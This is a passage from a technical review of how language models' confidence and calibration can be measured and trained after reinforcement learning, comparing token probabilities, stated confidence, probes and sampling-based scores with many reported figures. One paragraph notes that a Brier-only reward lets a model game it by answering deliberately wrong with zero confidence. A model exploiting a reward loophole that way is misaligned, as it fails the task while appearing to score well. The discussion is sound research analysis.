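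Gao and colleagues' Brier training also targets the token probabilities, and on MMLU-Pro it gave accuracy 2.6 to 4.1 points higher than GRPO did. On a second task, judging whether a proposed answer to a school mathematics problem was right, the smallest model became better at ranking its answers but 2.7 points less accurate, or 2.0 points with two more training runs. In a larger model on this task, the readings saturated even under the Brier score, and the log score worked better. The method gives the chain of thought no reward, and most chains in these experiments stopped at 256 or 320 tokens. The experiments therefore show how to train the final reading, but not how to combine this with the long reasoning that makes RLVR worthwhile.

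### Using token confidence to select answers

Saturated probabilities can still be useful if their order is informative. For the GRPO model of Ma and colleagues, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 across the five mathematics benchmarks, lower than before training on four of them and higher on the fifth. An earlier paper, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), reports that the commercial chat models GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7 and 22.7 percent of MMLU questions, respectively. After recalibration, rejecting the questions with low confidence still reduced the error rate to roughly the intended level.

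These results are more favourable than those on MMLU-Pro, where GRPO models assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to most of their wrong answers. The choice of tokens may explain part of the difference. Gao and colleagues used only the probability of the answer letter, which comes after the reasoning is finished. Ma and colleagues define confidence over the tokens of the response, which would include places in the reasoning where the model was still unsure. The models and tasks also differ, so testing this explanation requires computing both measures on the same responses. The token probabilities of the question itself are a poor substitute, since entropy over the prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy in Jin and colleagues' model.

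A high AUROC over a whole benchmark also doesn't show that confidence can identify the right answer among several responses to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times, is right nine times and always has a confidence of 0.98. It answers a hard question ten times, is right once and always has a confidence of 0.90. AUROC over the 20 responses is 0.90 because confidence separates the easy question from the hard one. But within each question every response has the same confidence, so picking the most confident one is no better than picking at random. To test whether token confidence can select answers, an evaluator should compute AUROC separately for each question that has both right and wrong responses and average the results.

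## Confidence that the model states or that is read from its internal states

A user can also ask the model to write its confidence as a number, such as "90%", after its answer. This stated confidence requires no access to token probabilities, but the model still samples the number's tokens from a distribution that reinforcement learning may have narrowed.

### Stated confidence after ordinary RLVR

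As with saturated token probabilities, a model that always states 100 percent has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.5. RLVR can bring models close to this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The trained model had an error rate of 37.0 percent, an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Its error rate was 21.1 percent, its ECE was 0.211, its Brier score was 0.210, and its AUROC was 0.502, down from 0.644 before RLVR.

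The model in the HotpotQA experiment stated its confidence only when the researchers tested it, not during RLVR. The reward therefore can't have directly favoured stating high confidence, and the change must have come through the shared weights.

The results in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* are more favourable. GRPO on mathematics raised the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.644 to 0.775 and lowered its ECE from 0.472 to 0.199. Most of the drop in ECE came from better answers, since accuracy rose from 43.9 to 70.6 percent. On tasks unlike the training data, accuracy improves less and calibration gets worse. Damani and colleagues found that average ECE on six other benchmarks rose from 0.40 to 0.46 after RLVR, and Finlay and colleagues found that ECE rose on all three of their question-answering tests for both model sizes.

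There is also evidence that reasoning helps. Damani and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models can improve their calibration through slow, introspective thinking, and Mei and colleagues (2025), who found the same benefit but observed that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident. These findings are compatible with harm from RLVR, because a chain of thought can bring up reasons for doubt even if the reward gives the model no incentive to report them. When Damani and colleagues told their RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number, ECE on the other benchmarks fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about its level before training.

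### Rewarding an honest number

A better incentive is to score the number itself. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states a confidence of $c$. The expected squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $c$, so the average error is lowest when $c = p$, which makes the Brier score proper. If $p$ is 0.7, the average error is 0.21 when the model states 0.7 and 0.30 when it states 1.

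The Brier score alone would be a bad reward, because a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and pay no penalty. Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), therefore adds a reward for correctness $R$, which is 1 or 0:

$$r = R - (c-R)^2$$

When the model reports its true chance of being right, $c = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This is 0.49 for an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30 percent chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong one. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and reports its true chance.

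Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scores also work if the reward for correctness is large enough. The log score, which is proper but unbounded, does not work. An honest answer with a 30 percent chance of being correct would earn 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31 on average under the log score, less than the deliberately wrong answer.

### RLCR compared with plain RLVR

For the HotpotQA experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 questions. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each, so the model sometimes lacked the facts it needed. The table includes three other ways to estimate confidence in the RLVR model's answers: the average probability of the answer tokens, a linear classifier on the model's last layer, and a second language model trained to predict correctness.

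| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA, accuracy (%) | HotpotQA, ECE | HotpotQA, AUROC | Six other tasks, ECE | Six other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer tokens | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, linear classifier | 63.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLVR, second model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
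| RLCR, stated | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, and it made the model's stated confidence better at ranking answers. The RLVR model's token probabilities ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than that, but their ECE was 0.36. On the other tasks, RLCR had the best values in both columns, but its average calibration error of 21 points is still large. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

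RLCR compares less favorably on mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, accuracy was 72.9 percent with RLVR and 72.7 percent with RLCR, and ECE was 0.26 with RLVR and 0.10 with RLCR. The second language model also had an ECE of 0.10, but it was better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR.

In RLCR, the model also analyses its uncertainty before stating its confidence as a number. Without this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose to 0.09, whereas the RLVR model had an ECE of 0.34 even with the analysis. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward.

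### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains a model to state one confidence before it reasons and another afterward, because different information is available at each point. The target for the first is the share of correct responses in the group, and the target for the second is whether the particular response is correct. If three of eight responses are correct, the first target is 0.375 for all eight, while the second is 1 for each correct response and 0 for each wrong one. The reward for each confidence depends on its squared error, and the model also earns a reward for a correct answer.

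They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. For a controlled comparison, they reimplemented simplified versions of earlier methods with the same training algorithm. One of these, CoCA, asks for confidence only before the reasoning. For CALIBER, the table uses the second number. The training did not include GPQA, the set of difficult science questions.

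| Training | 7B, maths, ECE | 7B, maths, AUROC | 30B, maths, ECE | 30B, maths, AUROC | 30B, GPQA, ECE | 30B, GPQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.400 | 0.503 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.130 | 0.618 |
| DCPO, simplified | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 | 0.100 | 0.697 |
| CoCA, simplified | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.190 | 0.571 |
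| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.025 | 0.731 |

CoCA's ECE of 0.023 for the larger model is nearly the best in the column, but its AUROC is at chance, as if the model gave its average accuracy as its confidence for every answer.

CALIBER's accuracy was 0.9 points below RLVR's in the smaller model and 1.6 points below in the larger. The mathematics results for all the methods are somewhat too favourable, because Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same questions they tested it on. The results on other tasks don't have this problem. CALIBER had the lowest ECE on GPQA and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, in both model sizes. In the smaller model, however, its AUROC on GPQA was only 0.585, so its confidence mostly matched its average accuracy and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions,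 all the models answered only about 5 percent correctly, and CALIBER's ECE was 0.296 in the smaller model and 0.399 in the larger.

To test whether the targets matter, Finlay and colleagues swapped them. This raised ECE on all three question-answering tests in both models, but slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE on mathematics. The evidence for matching each number to its own target therefore comes mainly from unfamiliar tasks.

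### Why stated numbers cluster

Without a special training schedule, the first number in CALIBER soon collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. CALIBER therefore trains that number alone for the first 400 of 500 steps in the smaller model and the first 100 in the larger.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* measures this clustering by the effective number of values, $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the share of responses that state the value $v$. If a model states 0.9 in half of its responses, 0.95 in 30 percent and 1.0 in the rest, the effective number is 2.6. The measured effective number was below ten after training with each of GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. The clustering was already visible before this training, so these reinforcement learning runs didn't create it, but even rewards for calibration didn't remove it.

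*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same starting point in Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5 percent of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high even for wrong answers. The entropy of the confidence tokens stayed low throughout RLCR training, and the number of distinct confidence values per question closely followed it.

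They attribute this to the same update rule that narrows answers, which changes an option's logit in proportion to the option's current probability. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.3, and the model states 0.9 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. The gradient for the honest value's logit is 0.0036. If the model stated both values equally often, the gradient would be 0.09, which is 25 times as large. A proper score rewards the honest number most on average, but a model that almost never states that number gets very little push toward it.

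GRPO's division by the standard deviation may add to the problem, since Bereket and Leskovec found that it drives stated probabilities to extremes. Wang and colleagues include this division in their description of GRPO, while Finlay and colleagues left it out. Running RLCR with and without the division from the same checkpoint would show how much of the clustering comes from the starting distribution.

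An evaluator with access to token probabilities can recover some of the lost detail without retraining by computing the expected confidence. Suppose the model is about to write the digit after "0.". If 9 has a probability of 0.9 and 5 has a probability of 0.1, the expected confidence is 0.86. If 9 has a probability of 0.999, the expected confidence is 0.90. In both cases the sampled number would usually be 0.9. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, using the expected confidence instead of the sampled number raised AUROC for every trained model, for example from 0.775 to 0.864 for GRPO on mathematics. ECE there fell only from 0.199 to 0.192. The digits' probabilities therefore still held information about which answers were right, and sampling a single number discarded part of it.

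### CalibSFT

Wang and colleagues try to correct the starting distribution before reinforcement learning begins. Their method, CalibSFT, uses supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses with new confidence numbers. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 30 percent of the time, correct responses get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones 0.15, which average to 0.30 over all the responses. Because 61 percent of the original targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select the same number of responses for each target value. The model learns to write the new numbers on all the selected responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

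They tested five ways of training stated confidence on Qwen3-8B, with and without CalibSFT first. The table shows RLCR and DCPO. DCPO, from Ma and colleagues, rewards the answer and the confidence separately. The values are averages over eight mathematics and eight non-mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Maths, accuracy (%) | Maths, ECE | Maths, AUROC | Other tasks, ECE | Other tasks, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
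| None | 59.3 | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR | 64.2 | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5 | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3 | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2 | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| DCPO | 64.7 | 0.122 | 0.782 | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8 | 0.104 | 0.851 | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all five methods on both groups of benchmarks. It helped most where the starting distribution had done the most damage. On MinervaMath, a hard benchmark, it lowered DCPO's ECE from 0.291 to 0.088 and raised its AUROC from 0.636 to 0.760. On the AIME 2026 competition problems, with responses limited to 10,000 tokens, it lowered RLCR's ECE from 22.71 to 10.97 percent.

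Without CalibSFT, RLCR's stated confidence varied little with difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1 percent lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7 percent lower. Wang and colleagues also report that AUROC failed to rise during RLCR training, and conclude that the model learned to be calibrated on average but not to tell right answers from wrong ones. In their benchmark results, however, AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.719 before training to 0.824 after RLCR, so RLCR did improve the ranking, though less than it could have with a broader starting distribution.

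On other tasks, CalibSFT alone lowered ECE but also lowered AUROC, from 0.657 to 0.612. Supervised training had taught the model to state lower confidence on unfamiliar questions, but not which answers warranted it. The reinforcement learning that followed improved the ranking, raising AUROC to between 0.71 and 0.73, but many wrong answers still received higher confidence than right ones.

### Replacing the number with a trained readout

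*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes not sampling a confidence number, because sampling causes two problems. First, the number varies randomly, and its variance adds to the expected squared error. If a model states 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability when 0.7 would be right, the added error is 0.01. Second, training can't differentiate through a sampled number, so the calibration loss reaches the model only as a reward for whichever number it wrote.

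The paper's method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H for high and L for low confidence. At a fixed place after the answer, it computes their relative probability from their logits $z_H$ and $z_L$:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

Training adjusts $c$ directly to reduce $(c-t)^2$, where the target $t$ is halfway between the correctness of the response and the average correctness of its group. A policy gradient still trains the answer, and responses whose correctness differs most from $c$ get more weight.

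On mathematics, CREDO had an average ECE of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.933 over three training runs. RLCR had 0.159 and 0.831, and DCPO had 0.217 and 0.848. DCPO's ECE was much lower in the other two papers, 0.128 and 0.122, but they used different sets of benchmarks. The readout also gave users 372 distinct values at which to set a cut-off for accepting answers, compared with 15 for RLCR. When the researchers trained on programming and tested on mathematics, which is a milder test than moving from mathematics to trivia, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.855, again the best of the group.

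Training the same readout only through a reward gave an ECE of 0.262, so the calibration comes from the direct loss. CREDO also had the highest accuracy, but this advantage was sensitive to the training settings. In one training run, increasing the weight of the calibration loss from 0.03 to 0.05 lowered accuracy on mathematics from 75.3 to 70.8 percent, close to GRPO's average of 70.6. The calibration results varied much less between settings.

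The readout can saturate as well. The gradient of its loss contains the factor $c(1-c)$, which is 0.25 at $c = 0.5$ but about 0.01 at $c = 0.99$. A readout that starts with $c$ close to 1 would therefore learn slowly from its errors, much like a model that always states the same number.

### Probes of internal states

One can also train a separate classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal representations, leaving the model unchanged. These representations, which some contamination tests also use, can help predict whether an answer is right. A linear probe takes the representation vector $h$ at one layer and position and computes $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$, with $w$ and $b$ fitted to responses already marked right or wrong.

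*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* gives direct evidence that this works after ordinary RLVR. It trained a separate classifier of this kind on a GRPO model whose reward had depended only on accuracy. On mathematics, the classifier reached an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902, close to CREDO's 0.094 and 0.933 in the same run, while the GRPO model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.820. A model can therefore state too much confidence even when its internal states contain information about its errors.

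In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to fit a linear probe to reasoning models' representations just before the answer. They then tested the probe, unchanged, on three other datasets of factual questions. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence, ECE | Probe, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 0.178 | 0.015 |
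| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0 | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6 | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The result on EntityQuestions is impressive because the probe adjusted to a much lower accuracy without new training data and had an AUROC of 0.913. On SimpleQA, assigning zero confidence to every answer would have given an ECE of 0.066, lower than the probe's. When Xi and colleagues applied the probe to mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

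The linear classifier that Damani and colleagues tried did much worse, with an AUROC of 0.55 on HotpotQA. It used the last layer. Xi and colleagues found that the best layers were about 60 to 65 percent of the way through the model, and that performance on new datasets declined toward the output. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, though the models and questions also differed.

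A good probe can still be poor at choosing among answers to the same question. Within questions that had both right and wrong responses, AUROC was only 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Picking the response with the highest probe score was about as accurate as a majority vote. The probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it could not.

Xi and colleagues also used the probe to train a model to state better-calibrated confidence. They replaced the stated confidence in sampled responses with the probe's score and fine-tuned the base checkpoint on the edited responses. Average ECE on the three new datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113. It fell further, to 0.099, when they gave every response to a question the same average score, which is consistent with the probe's weakness at distinguishing between responses to the same question.

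Other experiments suggest that probes depend heavily on the question. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes of a forecasting model reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before the model began reasoning. The probes' calibration depended strongly on how they combined the vectors from different positions. More complex probes aren't necessarily better. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, with 600 training examples per subject, small neural networks overfitted and had substantially higher calibration error than linear probes.

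*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that response length, answer form and problem difficulty also predict correctness, so a probe can score well using only these features. An evaluator should compare the probe, on the same responses, with a simple classifier given only those three features.

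## Disagreement between samples as a sign of uncertainty

An evaluator can ask a model the same question several times instead of reading its probabilities or asking it to state its confidence as a number. If the answers differ, the model is probably uncertain. Semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind, needs no access to the model's probabilities or internal states, but it does need samples that can differ.

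### From samples to a score

The evaluator samples several responses, often five or ten, at a temperature well above zero. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, puts two responses in the same group if each follows from the other. The score is the entropy over the groups. A group's probability can be its share of the responses or the sum of their sequence probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups add up to 1. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) recounts that a 2024 *Nature* article by Farquhar and colleagues applied the method, then a year old, to hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers.

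Suppose ten responses to a question about Australia's capital name Sydney six times, Canberra three times and Melbourne once. Semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, a reasonable sign that the majority answer may be wrong. If training then makes the model say Sydney all ten times, the responses form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is $-1 \cdot \log 1 = 0$, the same as if all ten had correctly named Canberra.

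A model need not be fully deterministic for this to happen. If Sydney has a probability of 0.95, about 60 percent of batches of ten contain nothing else, and at 0.99 about 90 percent do. Let $u_w$ be the share of wrongly answered questions on which all samples agree, and $u_r$ the same share for correctly answered ones. Even if semantic entropy ranked everything else perfectly, it could not exceed

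$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - u_w + \tfrac{1}{2}u_w u_r$$

because a unanimous wrong answer ties with unanimous right ones and looks safer than all the others. With both shares at 0.4, the ceiling is 0.68.

### Unanimous answers on TruthfulQA

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often samples agree on TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. An instruction-tuned model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and on 40 percent of the questions all ten answers fell into a single group. Any score based on disagreement is the same for all of these questions, so its AUROC is 0.500, which is chance level. Token entropy, computed from one greedy response, reached 0.603 on the same questions.

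That advantage is small. On questions with more than one group, token entropy scored 0.587 and semantic entropy 0.572, so both were weak even where the samples disagreed. Token entropy may also partly reflect response length. In a regression on 200 of the questions, it was not significant once length was included, although a signal this weak could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

The 40 percent figure depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method merges responses that share enough pairs of adjacent characters. Raising its similarity threshold from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the rate from 59 to 29 percent. Merging responses by the similarity of their embeddings, vectors that represent their meaning, gives 79 percent. But on questions where the embeddings put every response in one group, only 19 percent of response pairs entailed each other in both directions, according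 to a natural language inference (NLI) model.

With the standard NLI grouping, the sampled answers formed a single group on only 6 to 9 percent of the first 200 questions, compared with 28.5 percent under character overlap. The AUROC of semantic entropy was still only 0.50 to 0.51. Unanimous answers were too rare to be the main reason for this failure. NLI models often separate paraphrases, which adds noise, and the evaluated model may also vary its answers for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

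Liu limited responses to 40 tokens, which cut many of them off. In a test of 50 questions with Qwen3-14B, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered the single-group rate from 32 to 8 percent. Some of that drop occurred simply because longer texts have more room to differ in wording.

Raising the temperature helped less. With five samples on 50 questions, the rate was 62 percent at a temperature of 0.3, 42 percent at 1 and 38 percent at 1.5. The last two figures differ by only two questions. If training has made the alternative answers very unlikely, the model still rarely samples them at a higher temperature. For example, if the leading answer has a probability of 0.99 against a single rival, a temperature of 1.5 lowers it to 0.955, and five samples still agree about 80 percent of the time.

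### Which training stage is responsible

Liu compared models before and after post-training on the first 200 questions, using character overlap to group the answers.

| Model | Questions with one group (%) | Average groups per ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0 | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction-tuned | 28.5 | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0 | 9.28 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 1.5 | 8.63 |
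| after DPO as well | 4.0 | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0 | 9.46 |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 0.0 | 9.02 |
| after DPO and RLVR as well | 0.5 | 9.31 |

The Qwen comparison shows that post-training as a whole has a large effect, but not which stage causes it, because Qwen has not released a checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning alone. The base model's answers are not ideal for detecting uncertainty either. Ten samples formed more than nine groups on average, and semantic entropy averaged 2.16 nats out of a possible 2.30, so uncertain questions can't score much higher than the average.

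Liu blames DPO based on results from the Mistral models. DPO doesn't train on the model's own samples, so it is not strictly reinforcement learning. The evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because the rise from 1.5 to 4.0 percent is a difference of only five questions, and supervised fine-tuning reduced the average number of groups by about as much as DPO did.

The Llama recipe, Tulu 3, is the only one in the table known to include RLVR. Its final model gave unanimous answers on one question out of 200, and the number of groups rose after DPO and RLVR. Liu did not test the two stages separately for this recipe, so one may have offset the other. Either way, these results don't support the idea that RLVR always makes sampled answers unanimous.

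Liu's explanation is that post-training removes differences between responses but leaves much of the token entropy intact. Token and answer entropy can diverge, as they did in ProRL and DAPO-32B, but the Mistral models don't fit Liu's explanation well because their token entropy fell more than their semantic entropy. After DPO, they kept 66 percent of the base model's token entropy and 87 percent of its semantic entropy.

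### Other evidence on repeated wrong answers

The basic failure is well supported outside Liu's study. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, drew ten responses per question from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. For about 12 percent of the hallucinations, all ten were identical. By the formula above, the highest possible AUROC with that share is at least 0.88. The measured AUROC was 0.705, so most of the shortfall from 1 must have other causes, including wrong answers that the model repeated in different words.

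Nakkiran and colleagues, whose comparison of Mistral versions also pointed to DPO, found that instruction-tuned models were often overconfident when confidence was measured by agreement between samples. When the models used a chain of thought, however, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder problems.

The best evidence on reasoning models is more favourable to sampling. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Nemotron families on mathematics, science and trivia. For each question they took one response and measured how many of 100 others reached the same answer. The table shows averages across 36 combinations of model and dataset.

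| Source of confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.836 | 0.090 |
| Token probabilities, whole response | 0.655 | 0.197 |
| Token probabilities, answer only | 0.622 | 0.296 |
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 0.268 |

Liu found the opposite order. The models here reasoned before answering, so their samples could diverge along the way. Drawing 100 samples can also reveal an alternative that ten would miss. TruthfulQA's questions also target misconceptions, which a model is likely to repeat. Agreement was better calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.037) than on the other questions (0.144).

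The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR, because some of the nine models learned to reason by supervised training on a stronger model's output, and none was measured both before and after reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR and found that answer entropy always fell, but lower entropy can still separate right answers from wrong ones. Determining whether RLVR weakens that separation would require comparing the AUROC of semantic entropy for one model on the same questions before and after RLVR.

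Drawing 100 samples takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues trained a predictor on pairs of responses, using only whether the two agreed. Averaged over many questions, these yes-or-no observations show how agreement depends on the model's internal state. The predictor needs one response at test time. Its ECE was 0.083, but its AUROC was only 0.685, so most of the ability to rank answers came from the samples.

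### Small models with almost no token entropy

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports the opposite pattern to Liu's. The study covers four models with 0.36 to 1 billion parameters on five benchmarks, each with one or more larger models to fall back on. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and dataset, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits, whether the answers were right or wrong. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B answered D with a token entropy of 0.000, although the correct answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Their semantic entropy is

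$$-0.4\log_2 0.4 - 3 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 1.922 \text{ bits}$$

or 1.33 nats. This exceeded the cut-off, so the question went to a model with 3 billion parameters, which answered B.

Both patterns are possible because the two scores measure different kinds of spread. Suppose a model writes a 100-token solution in which only the first token is uncertain, and that token leads to the answer D, A, B or C with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Average token entropy is 0.013 nats, but semantic entropy is 1.33 nats. Now suppose a model always answers Sydney but varies the wording, with 0.5 nats of entropy at each token. Semantic entropy is zero, but average token entropy is 0.5 nats. Each score is useful only if its kind of spread survives training and is larger when the model is wrong.

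Mudgal's numbers are less reliable than this explanation. The paper describes short answers in which every token has a probability above 0.999, but the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.7, using only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. Under those settings, a letter with a probability of 0.999 would be chosen every time. The samples and the token entropies must therefore describe different distributions, perhaps because the software altered the probabilities before recording them, or because some samples contained reasoning.

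Some accuracies also suggest errors in extracting the answers. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0 percent and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored between 5 and 8 percent, while guessing would give 50 percent. Such errors could also have made samples appear to disagree when they didn't.

The gains from consulting a larger model also do not prove that semantic entropy identified the errors. Accuracy on an easy science test rose from 15 to 65 percent when SmolLM2-360M could pass questions to Phi-3.5-mini, but a much better model would raise accuracy on almost any questions it received. There was no comparison with passing on the same number of questions chosen at random, and each combination was tested on only 20 to 50 questions. Gemma3-1B repeated its wrong answers so consistently that semantic entropy stayed near zero and was no help in choosing which questions to pass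 on.

### Using logits when all samples agree

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, designed a score for unanimous answers. It keeps the sampling and grouping but replaces the groups' probabilities with the logits of the tokens in them. For a group $c$ among $n$ samples, where response $i$ has $T_i$ tokens and $z$ is the logit of the token written, the score is

$$U(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in c}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z\big(x_t^{(i)}\big)$$

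Lower energy means more confidence. Logits contain information that is lost when they are converted to probabilities. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 5 have the same probabilities as two with logits of 20 and 15, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, but the energies of the two pairs are 10 apart. The hope is that logits are higher on material the model has seen often in training.

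The table gives results for two models on trivia and on factual questions in Chinese. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from another figure in the paper.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Semantic Energy, AUROC | Wrong when all samples agree (%) | Semantic Energy when all agree, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 44 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.696 | 0.748 | 25 | 0.621 |
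| ERNIE-21B, Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 23 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B, trivia | 0.751 | 0.810 | 14 | 0.658 |

Where all samples agreed, the average gain over semantic entropy was about 13 points, from 0.50 to 0.63. (Liu gives the result as about 0.565, apparently reading 13 points as 13 percent of 0.5.) The gain also appeared when Qwen3-8B wrote a chain of thought first. But semantic entropy is the paper's only baseline, and any informative score would beat it on these questions. The average log-probability of the same responses might do just as well.

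Ma, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss depends only on probabilities, so it does not fix the overall level of the logits. Policy-gradient updates do not fix it either. Reinforcement learning could therefore shift that level without changing the model's knowledge, and a cut-off chosen on one checkpoint may not work for the next.

Token probabilities are a fallback that takes less compute. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records the average log-probability of one response from the largest group, in case a model is consistently wrong but still unsure of its wording. Liu's 0.603 shows a modest benefit in that situation. The signal may be weaker after RLVR, since most wrong answers from the GRPO models of Gao and colleagues had an answer-token probability of at least 0.99. Evaluators using this fallback should compute its AUROC only on questions where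 all the samples agree, because a good score over a whole benchmark could come entirely from questions where they disagree.

### Rephrasing the question

A collapsed model may give the same answer every time to one wording of a question and a different answer to another wording. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) has a model rewrite the question, then discards versions that are too close to the original or too far from it in meaning. If seven of ten wordings always produce the answer Sydney and three always produce Canberra, the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.61 nats, although each wording alone has an entropy of zero. The total is the sum of the average entropy within each wording and the mutual information between wording and answer, similar to how *RAGEN-2* splits the entropy of reasoning. Sampling from one wording can detect only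 the variety within that wording, while sampling across several also detects the mutual information, which collapse does not necessarily remove.

Comparing answers to different wordings of a question can mislead too. Rewording may change what the question asks, and a model that has firmly learned a misconception will repeat it however the question is phrased. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a stricter design. It combines rephrased questions with four wordings of the instruction and several sampling settings to tell whether an answer changes with the question or only with the instruction.

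### Consulting the base model

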